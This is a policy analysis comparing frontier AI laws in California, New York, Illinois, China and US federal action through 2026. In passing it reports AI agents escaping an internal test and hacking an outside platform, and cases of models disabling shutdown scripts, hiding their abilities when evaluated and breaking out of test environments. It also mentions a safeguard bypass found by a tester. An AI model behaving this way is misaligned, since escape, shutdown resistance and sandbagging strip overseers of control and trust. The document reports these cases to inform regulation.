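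The final law gives the state few ways to verify what developers report. According to an earlier analysis for the California Assembly, the July 2025 version would have required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, after a delay to let the auditing industry grow. The enacted law requires developers only to describe how they approach the use of outside assessors, so nobody independent has to check a company's account of itself before the Attorney General investigates. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. Ziosi and colleagues, who support the law's approach, concluded in November 2026 that California still needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

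Arnold and Llerena object to SB 53 requiring the most information at deployment. They want transparency laws to focus less on that stage because a developer's most capable models are often available only to its own staff, sometimes with fewer safeguards. SB 53 does cover internal use, but the public gets a report on each model only at deployment.

Newsom's office defends SB 53 as a law that the state can update. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider, among other things, whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it. The review does not cover the definitions of deployment or a critical safety incident, so legislators would have to revisit those on their own initiative.

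### The first year

The first public allegation of a breach came five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, with a system card. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required safeguards at that level to prevent a model from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

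Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI denied any violation. The company called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. It interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown in tests. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

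The dispute showed that a company's own framework is hard to enforce when the developer writes the rule, interprets it and runs the tests that decide whether it applies. OpenAI may have sincerely believed its reading, but that would not excuse a failure to follow the framework if a court read the text differently. Clarifying a safety rule in the document that announces the release is also awkward. If the clarification materially changed the framework, OpenAI also had to publish the modified framework and a justification. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it does not appear to have brought a case over the release.

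In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At a hearing on 10 August, a state official said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory incident report. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to Mission Local. Outsiders can check whether a framework and a system card exist, but not whether a company has sent its internal-use summaries. The state's first annual report on incidents, with the companies' names removed, is not due until 1 January 2027.

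Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the hack. He may be right, but whether its safeguards would have prevented the escape depends on how well OpenAI would have carried them out. OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, called on California in August to strengthen the law. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) suggested that tougher rules might also protect OpenAI's lead over smaller competitors.

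Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the hack that month and subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General's Office), Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and obstructed the investigation. He also writes that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

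On the first page of the complaint, Bonta invokes California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. One likely reason is that SB 53 provides only for capped penalties, while the older laws also let a court order a company to change its conduct. SB 53 expressly leaves those remedies in place. The unfair competition law also covers business practices that are unlawful under other statutes, so the case could still lead a court to consider whether OpenAI complied with SB 53.

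## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315: what two later state laws moved or added

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed California's SB 53. The New York bill was stricter than SB 53. It required a developer to have a safety protocol before deploying a frontier model, and it banned any deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to change it. The amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, follows California's law closely and drops the ban. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, also follows California's law but adds a yearly independent audit.

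### The RAISE Act as first passed

According to the law firm Hunton's summary, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), the bill covered developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models. They had to put a written safety and security protocol in place before deploying a frontier model. According to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, the law firm Cooley's comparison of the two texts, the protocol had to set out protections against critical harm, cybersecurity measures, testing procedures and the senior staff responsible for compliance. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of model behaviour.

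The ban on releasing a model that was too dangerous was separate from the developer's duty to follow its protocol, so a developer could have followed its protocol perfectly and still broken the law by releasing such a model. The maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act with Assemblymember Alex Bores, argued for it partly by pointing to developers' own warnings. The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* cites OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat.

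Both duties depended on deployment, which New York may have defined more broadly than California did. An earlier draft published by the New York State Senate counted using a model as deploying it. If the legislature kept that definition, the ban could have applied to a model used only by the developer's own staff.

### Which duties the amendment moved

Hochul objected in a memorandum that the 2025 bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*. The amendment, published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the earlier text.

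| Duty on large developers | June 2025 text | March 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Written safety protocol or framework | Before deployment | At all times |
| No deployment at unreasonable risk of critical harm | At deployment | Removed |
| Transparency report | None | By deployment |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | None | Every three months, or on an agreed schedule |
| Disclosure statement | None | Before developing, deploying or operating a model in the state |

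The amended act does not forbid developers from releasing dangerous models. The legislature wrote in its findings that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care, but the findings create no duty. As in California, a developer must withhold a dangerous model only if it has promised to do so in its own framework.

Other duties now start earlier. Suppose a company starts training the example model on 1 June 2027, finishes in July and launches it on 1 December. Under the 2025 text, it could have waited until launch to adopt a protocol. If it has enough revenue to count as large, it now needs a framework and a disclosure statement when training starts. At least one summary of internal-use risks is also due between the end of training and the launch.

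The 2025 text might not have covered this model, because it applied only to models whose computing cost more than $100 million. At the rental price Heim and Koessler used, this model's computing would cost about $84 million. The amendment removed the cost test and a clause covering models distilled from a frontier model, meaning smaller models trained to imitate it. Distilled models now count only if their own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

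The amendment also delayed the law's effective date to 1 January 2027. The 2025 text was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it on 19 December. She signed the amendment on 27 March, so the stricter 2025 version appears to have been formally in force for about a week.

### What New York adds to California's model

A New York framework covers the same ten subjects as a Californian one, but the developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, treats the two states' wording as the same. The difference is small, but New York's Attorney General could argue in court that a framework promising only "appropriate" testing is not detailed enough to comply.

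A larger difference is the new office in the Department of Financial Services, which Hochul's administration calls the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Large developers fund it in proportionate shares. It receives their statements, summaries and incident reports, and can adopt rules to implement the act. It may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as requiring developers to send it their frameworks or more information after an incident. New York can therefore add a reporting duty, possibly at an earlier stage of development, without passing another law. The office probably could not use this power to restore the deployment ban, because the additions named in the act all concern information.

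The office also has more control over the summaries of internal use than Cal OES does. A developer that wants to report less often than every three months needs the office's agreement, whereas SB 53 lets the developer specify another reasonable schedule itself. New York's office may share the summaries with other government bodies, which partly addresses Arnold and Llerena's complaint about SB 53. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing confidential safety reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use.

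SB 53 has no equivalent of the RAISE Act's disclosure statement. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York until it has filed the statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and three contacts. A privately held company must list anyone who owns 5 percent or more, but a publicly traded one must list only owners of 50 percent or more, so it may have no owners to list. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes ownership.

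Because the prohibition covers developing a model, the disclosure statement can be due before any other New York document about that model. The statement identifies the company's owners and contacts but includes nothing about the model's size, abilities or test results. The European Commission, by contrast, learns from an EU notification that a large model is coming. The New York office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file.

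New York spent the autumn of 2026 preparing to implement the RAISE Act. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported on 21 September that Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company, would be the office's deputy director. The registration portal for developers opened on 10 November and the deadline is 1 January, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reported that developers would have to register "come November", which was only when registration opened. Attorney General Letitia James announced the enforcement unit on 17 November. Neither WRFA nor EconoTimes reported any rules proposed under the office's new power.

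### Whether the rewrite was an improvement

Hochul's complaint about specificity has some merit. Two careful experts could disagree about whether a new model poses an "unreasonable" risk, and a developer might have learned the answer only after the state sued. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, defends laws of this kind more broadly, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Companies also benefit from similar duties in two large states, and Cooley thinks a single compliance programme for both is feasible.

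The rewrite still removed the only safety standard that developers did not write for themselves. Under the 2025 text, the state could have objected to the release of a model because it was too dangerous. Now the Attorney General can act only over a broken commitment, a missing or inadequate document, an unreported incident or a misleading statement. Lawmakers could have kept the ban on dangerous releases and made it more specific, such as by tying it to measurable levels of capability, as the EU code does for its risk tiers. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

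In return, the amended act gives the state information about internal use and requires a framework during training. These changes help the state learn about risks before release, but they do not replace a power to act on those risks.

Cooley also reports that the amendment removed an annual audit requirement and whistleblower protections. Cooley may be describing an earlier draft, because it mentions a spending test of $5 million per model that does not appear in Hunton's account of the bill as passed. Either way, the amended act contains neither provision, so an employee who discovers a breach has less specific protection in New York than in California.

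Hochul may return to stronger duties. In September she said the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI, according to Spangler. In November, Wilson (2026) reported in *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State* that Hochul planned to make AI regulation a main subject of her next annual address.

### Illinois's two starting dates

SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but some of its main duties start a year later. These dates appear in the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the text that passed the first chamber), and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the same phased start in the signed law.

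From January 2027, a large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement on file with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois. The statement's contents and the daily fine match New York's, but the developer must renew the statement every year. As in New York, a company that files and pays can operate regardless of its model's capabilities.

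The engrossed text sets no later date for release reports or summaries of internal use, so these duties also appear to start in January 2027. The duty to have a framework starts in January 2028, but a large developer's release report must summarise risk assessments made under its framework. For a year, Illinois will therefore require the summary without requiring the framework. Most companies will already have a framework, since California requires one at the same computing and revenue thresholds.

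Illinois is less clear than California about when a company first comes under the law. SB 53 counts the computing power that a developer "intends to use", while the Illinois text refers to someone who starts training a frontier model "using" more than 10^26 operations. The developer of the example model could argue that it had no frontier model until the run passed that figure on 17 July, and so needed no statement on 1 June. The state could persuasively reply that, on this reading, no model would be a frontier model when its training starts, so the words about starting the training would have little purpose.

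### What the Illinois auditor examines

A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the act on frameworks, release reports and related duties. It must also describe any material departures, recommend improvements and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have enough authority to carry out the framework.

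The auditor checks whether a company kept the promises in its framework, but the act does not require the auditor to test models or judge whether they are safe. If a company promises to test whether each model can help with biological weapons, the auditor can check that it ran the tests. If it promises to withhold any model that fails, the auditor can report a release that broke the promise. A company that promises neither might still pass the audit after releasing a dangerous model.

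The audit's timing also depends on the calendar. Suppose the example model trains in the summer of 2028 and launches on 1 December, and its developer receives an audit report each April. The April 2028 report comes before training has begun. The first report that can examine the launch arrives in April 2029, and the developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy. The public might therefore read it almost six months after the launch.

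The audit therefore checks a developer's compliance and does not prove that a model is safe before release. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it more accurately, as a third-party audit of developers' compliance, than Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, whose phrase "safety audits of frontier AI models" could suggest that the models themselves are checked. The EU code comes closer to a safety check before release because it has outside evaluators help assess the model itself before launch, with exceptions.

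### Whether the audit is worth having

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audit as independent verification, which the other two states lack. The dispute between the Midas Project and OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex shows why this could be useful. The Midas Project had to rely on public documents, but an auditor would be entitled to unredacted versions and any other materials it reasonably needed, and could judge whether the company had followed its rules. That judgment would come after the release but could still influence the next one.

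The audit gives companies another reason to promise little, because it is easier to pass when the framework is vague. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The act forbids them from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the result, but an auditor may still want to be hired again the next year. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which are well established for company accounts but much less so for AI safety. Illinois allows about 18 months from signing for an AI auditing industry to develop.

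The three frontier laws conflict less than objections to a patchwork of state laws suggest. Levi and colleagues describe such a patchwork emerging, and a White House official told Spangler that conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the three laws share the same core template, and Illinois bars its cities and counties from adding their own rules. The audit is an extra cost, but a company needs only one a year however many models it releases. Illinois would also let a developer comply with an equivalent federal law instead, provided that law required independent audits at least as strict.

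## China: security assessment and filing before a generative AI service opens to the public

Companies in China generally can't open a generative AI service to the public until the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has reviewed and accepted it. The CAC runs this procedure with its provincial offices. The EU, South Korea and the three US states let a developer release a model without an authority's consent. China's procedure has no compute threshold, so it covers small models as well as frontier ones, and it tests mainly for content that the state forbids.

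### The rules of 2022 and 2023

China has no general AI law. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) contrasts the EU's single act with China's separate rules for particular uses of AI. Three sets of these rules matter for a new chatbot.

Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview from the law firm Han Kun, lists the services covered, including news feeds, short-video recommendations, search rankings and online shopping. The rules also cover algorithms that generate content. A provider whose service can shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC.

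Under Article 24 of the 2022 rules, the provider must file its algorithm within ten working days after the service starts, so the service is already running when the regulator receives the filing. The filing includes a description of the service, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment. If the filing is complete, the CAC has 30 working days to record the algorithm and issue a number.

Rules on synthetic media followed in January 2023. They cover services that generate text, speech, music, images or virtual people, and extend algorithm filing to companies that supply the underlying technology. A provider must also carry out a security assessment when it launches a new product or function that can shape opinion or mobilise people.

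China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. Article 17, in AGORA's English text, requires providers whose services can shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment under existing state rules and to file their algorithms under the 2022 rules.

### Where the written law ends

Article 17 does not mention a separate filing for generative AI or a duty to wait for the regulator's consent. Read alone, its reference to the 2022 rules would let a company open a chatbot to the public and file up to ten working days later.

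The security assessment is due earlier. Under 2018 rules from the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security, a company must submit its assessment report before it opens a new service of this kind, but these rules don't require it to get approval.

Since 2023 the CAC has filled this gap in practice by running a generative AI filing process, separate from algorithm filing, and treating it as a condition of public launch. The Beijing Municipal Government reports in *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* that a model for a Mercedes-Benz electric car passed review by several national authorities and was "approved for operation".

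The Chinese word for filing, *bei'an*, normally means lodging documents for the record. One likely reason for using it here is that Chinese ministries can't create a licence through their own rules. Only a law or a regulation of higher rank can do that. The label affects companies, since the Interim Measures set no time limit or pass marks for the CAC's decision on a generative AI filing, and an applicant therefore has little in the written law to hold the regulator to.

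A company with a new chatbot usually has to complete both generative AI filing, which comes before launch, and algorithm filing, which is due within ten days after launch. Accounts of Chinese law that mention only "filing" can therefore mislead readers about whether a company must file before or after launch.

### Services to the public that can shape opinion

The duty to file depends on who the service reaches and how it could affect public opinion. The 2018 rules cover forums, chat groups, short videos and live streams, as well as any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or can mobilise people for a particular activity.

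A chatbot that answers one user at a time fits that definition awkwardly, but regulators apply the definition broadly. The Mercedes-Benz model went through national filing even though it handles voice commands, navigation and cabin controls. A company that wants to offer a general chatbot to the public can safely assume it must file.

Article 2 of the Interim Measures covers services that provide generated content to the public within mainland China, according to the law firm Han Kun (2023). An organisation that develops or uses generative AI only for research or internal purposes, without offering it to that public, has no duty under the measures. Foreign companies that serve the Chinese public from abroad are covered.

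The measures therefore do not apply to the example model when training starts on 1 June, when the run passes 10^26 FLOP on 17 July, or during the four months of internal use. If the developer never offered the model to the public, it would never have to file. In California, by contrast, a large developer's duties would start on the first day of training.

The measures are less clear about two situations between internal use and a public launch. They don't define "the public", so a company that supplies a model to a few business customers could argue that it isn't serving the public. They also regulate the use of generative AI to provide a service, and a company that only posts a model's weights for download arguably isn't providing one. Anyone who then runs those weights as a public chatbot in China would have to file. The treatment of published weights matters because the leading Chinese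 developers release the weights of many of their best models.

### One service from self-assessment to publication

Suppose a company in Beijing trains the example model and plans to open it as a chatbot on 1 December. The company first assesses the service itself or hires an outside evaluator, and writes a report on its training data, the model's answers and its safeguards.

The company then applies to the CAC's office in Beijing. The application usually includes a form, the assessment report, the user agreement, the rules for the workers who label training data, the list of blocked keywords, and the test questions. Local officials check the documents and test the service through an account the company provides. They can send the application back for corrections.

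If the local office is satisfied, it passes the application to the national CAC, which reviews it with other authorities. A successful applicant receives a filing number, which it must display prominently with the model's name in its product or on the product's details page.

Beijing officials said in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time from four months to two by guiding applicants individually, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The company would have to apply by about 1 October at the new average, compared with about 1 August at the old one, less than a week after training ended. These averages are from one city with an unusually experienced office, so a careful company elsewhere would allow more time.

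After launch, the company has ten working days, until mid-December, for any algorithm filing it has not already made.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) publishes the names of filed services in batches. Its latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), appeared on 20 November and covers September and October. A service that completed filing at the start of September waited more than eleven weeks to appear in a national notice.

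By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed national filing. The total at the end of 2025 was 748, including 446 that the CAC added that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The pace also rose during 2026, from 48 new services in January and February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), to 133 in September and October, according to the CAC's notice.

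A company that builds an application directly on a model someone else has already filed can register the application with the local office instead of going through national filing. By the end of October, 955 applications or functions had completed this registration.

China's list includes more than a thousand services, while the EU code's safety chapter applies to a handful of companies. The Chinese rules do not require a deeper review for a frontier model than for a car's voice assistant.

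### The tests in the national standard

*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, contains the detailed tests and took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks a recommended standard, so companies have no direct legal duty to follow it. But according to its introduction, it supports filing, registration and testing, which makes it the natural standard for assessing an application. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it.

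An appendix lists 31 risks. Eight violate "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, or promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination. Twelve cover commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets, and harm to other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable answers, apply to services with higher safety needs, such as medical information.

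| Item tested | Minimum material | Result required |
|---|---|---|
| Generated content | Bank of 2,000 questions; at least 1,000 sampled | At least 90 percent of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | Bank of 500; at least 300 sampled | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions the model must answer | Bank of 500; at least 300 sampled | No more than 5 percent refused |
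| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type of data | At least 96 percent acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10 percent of all data of each type | At least 98 percent acceptable |

The 90 percent figure applies to the model's raw answers, before any filtering, so a company can't reach it by adding a keyword filter to a model whose raw answers fall short. Evaluators must measure it twice, once with people judging the answers and once with software, and both results must reach 90 percent.

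The model must answer questions about China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups, among other subjects, and may refuse no more than 15 in a sample of 300. In a separate test of questions it should refuse, it must refuse at least 285 of 300. The developer therefore has to train the model to discuss politics in an acceptable way, which is harder than training it to refuse everything sensitive.

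Companies also need a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which they must update weekly. They must update the question banks monthly.

Some of the standard's requirements concern work done long before launch. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, the company must sample the source's content, and it can't collect from that source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It must sample the data again after collection, and the same limit applies. During training, it must treat the safety of the model's answers as one of its main measures of quality and regularly check the model for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker can activate.

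Evaluators check much of this from records. A developer that trained a model for research and later decided to open it to the public would struggle to produce those records, and it can't easily remove unsuitable data from a finished model. The prospect of filing therefore affects how developers train any model meant for the Chinese public, even before they have a duty to file. The EU's copyright duty has a similar effect.

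Updates receive less outside scrutiny than first launches. The standard requires a company to repeat its own safety assessment after an "important" update but doesn't define "important". Although leading developers revise their models many times a year, the CAC's notice for September and October lists only one change to an existing filing, compared with 133 new filings. Some companies may file a new version as a new service, but many updates still seem to reach users without another national review.

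Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts. It cites fierce competition and the speed at which Chinese companies release new models.

### Forbidden content and frontier risks

None of the 31 risks specifically concerns help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, or a model that evades human control. Instructions for making a weapon would probably count as content that endangers national security or that other laws prohibit. A company could therefore include questions about making weapons in its question bank, but the standard doesn't require any.

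The scoring would also be poorly suited to these dangers. A pass rate of 90 percent allows 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000 and sets no minimum for each risk. If 50 of the 2,000 questions in the bank concern one risk, about 25 of them will appear in the sample, and a model could fail all 25 and still score 97.5 percent. The refusal test is stricter, but it also uses a single overall rate. An average may be a sensible measure for offensive remarks, but a few detailed answers about weapons could do more harm than hundreds of minor failures, so a developer needs to know the worst result.

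Most of the model tests also judge single answers to questions. They can show that a model refuses to explain a cyberattack, but not whether an AI agent would carry one out while working on another task, or whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The EU code is more demanding here because its named risks include loss of control and cyberattacks.

Chinese reviewers may test more than the standard lists cover, but outsiders can't tell because the reviews are not public. Unlike the other systems, China's also requires developers to satisfy officials before launch. This checkpoint could become useful against severe risks if officials tested for them.

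Chinese authorities have discussed these risks in detail, but they have done so in guidance. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026 under the CAC's direction, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework describes models that disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities when they recognised an evaluation, or broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems to improve their scores. It also warns of autonomous cyberattacks and of AI that improves itself faster than people can predict or control.

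The framework proposes grading risks by a system's level of intelligence and the setting and scale of its use. It includes guidelines for model research and development, so it covers earlier stages than the filing procedure does. But it is guidance from a standards committee and creates no penalties.

China still lacks routine professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails, according to Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre. Wang made the remark in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China National Radio. The national standard already requires companies to check for backdoors, so Wang's remark suggests that the means of verifying this requirement are still lacking.

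The authorities could add tests for weapons, cyberattacks or deception by revising the standard, without changing the Interim Measures. These tests would still apply only when a company prepared to offer a service to the public. China would need a new rule to cover models in training or internal use, because the Interim Measures themselves exempt them.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 China's legislature added an article on AI safety and development to the Cybersecurity Law, as Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2025) reported. The amendment took effect on 1 January 2026. The article commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. It gives future rules on AI a clearer basis in national law but doesn't itself require a developer to test, report or withhold a model.

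In April 2026, the CAC and four other departments announced more specific rules for AI services that imitate human personalities, such as virtual companions. The rules took effect in July. According to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026), providers must set out safety requirements for each stage of the service, from deployment and operation to upgrades and termination. Because the first of these stages is deployment, the rules do not change the obligations for training and internal development.

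The authorities enforced the filing duty more strictly in the same period. On 30 April 2026 the CAC began a four-month campaign against "disorder" in AI applications, and MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026) listed failure to complete large-model filing among the targets of its first phase. By the end of that phase, the authorities had acted against more than 14,000 AI products, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). That figure covers every kind of violation, including poor labelling of AI-generated content, so it doesn't show how many companies had skipped filing.

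App stores provide another check, because an unfiled service can lose access to users without any action by the CAC if a store looks for a filing number. In November, Apple added a page where developers can submit compliance declarations for generative AI apps they distribute in mainland China, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026).

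China may replace its separate rules with a general AI law. In July 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, called for faster work on one, Merits & Tree reported. Such a law could impose duties during training or internal use. Until lawmakers adopt one, the procedure before public launch remains China's main check on a new model.

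## US federal action in 2026: government access before release and the use of export controls

No US statute requires a developer to get federal approval before releasing a model, whereas China in practice requires approval for public services. But in June 2026 the federal government intervened in releases twice. On 2 June President Trump told officials to design a voluntary programme for examining the most capable models before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic withdrew them worldwide. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system.

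### The order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The agencies also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models qualify.

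In the same 60 days, officials had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Developers can use it to ask whether a model still in development is covered, and to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". They can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

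The order contains no compute threshold. A developer can estimate its training compute before a run starts, but it can't predict its model's score on a secret test. The developer may not learn that a model is covered until the model exists and the government has examined it.

The order counts the access period of up to 30 days back from the release to partners, which may come before the public release. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* describes the period as up to 30 days before public release. If the developer of the example model plans to give partners access on 1 November and the public on 1 December, the government could have the model from 2 October, 60 days before the public launch. By then the developer could have been using it internally for almost ten weeks. The order sets no minimum access period.

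Government testing before release predates the order. According to the Congressional Research Service, earlier agreements gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The order added a central role for the NSA and government involvement in choosing the first outside users.

Section 3(c) provides that nothing "in this section" authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The clause limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. A writer in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that Trump would in any case have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress to create mandatory licensing. The Commerce Department soon relied on an existing statute.

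### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic received the department's letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The letter required the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

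The two sides disagree about why this was necessary. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both sides (reportedly Amazon) had shown a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the method narrow and said the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that other public models could also find.

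The United States and the United Kingdom had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank. Passing a voluntary review therefore didn't guarantee that Anthropic could keep the model on the market.

In a letter on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Foreign employees of Anthropic and of those partners could use the model. The letter left the restriction on Fable 5 in place.

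OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 the same day, but only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said the government had requested this limit, and Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch. OpenAI described the limit as short-term and said it didn't think such a process should become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

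Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that this followed a national security review with the company. Anthropic restored access on 1 July. A week later, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6.

### How an export control acts on a release

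BIS, the Commerce office that surveyed AI developers in 2024, can require a licence before a company exports sensitive technology. It usually does so through public rules, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor exports to particular parties in China. The Anthropic letter was unprecedented in covering every foreign national worldwide.

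US law also treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). If using a model counts as receiving its technology, a developer needs a licence before any foreign person can use it. In that case, a developer that can't identify its foreign users can't offer the model publicly until BIS grants a licence or lifts the requirement.

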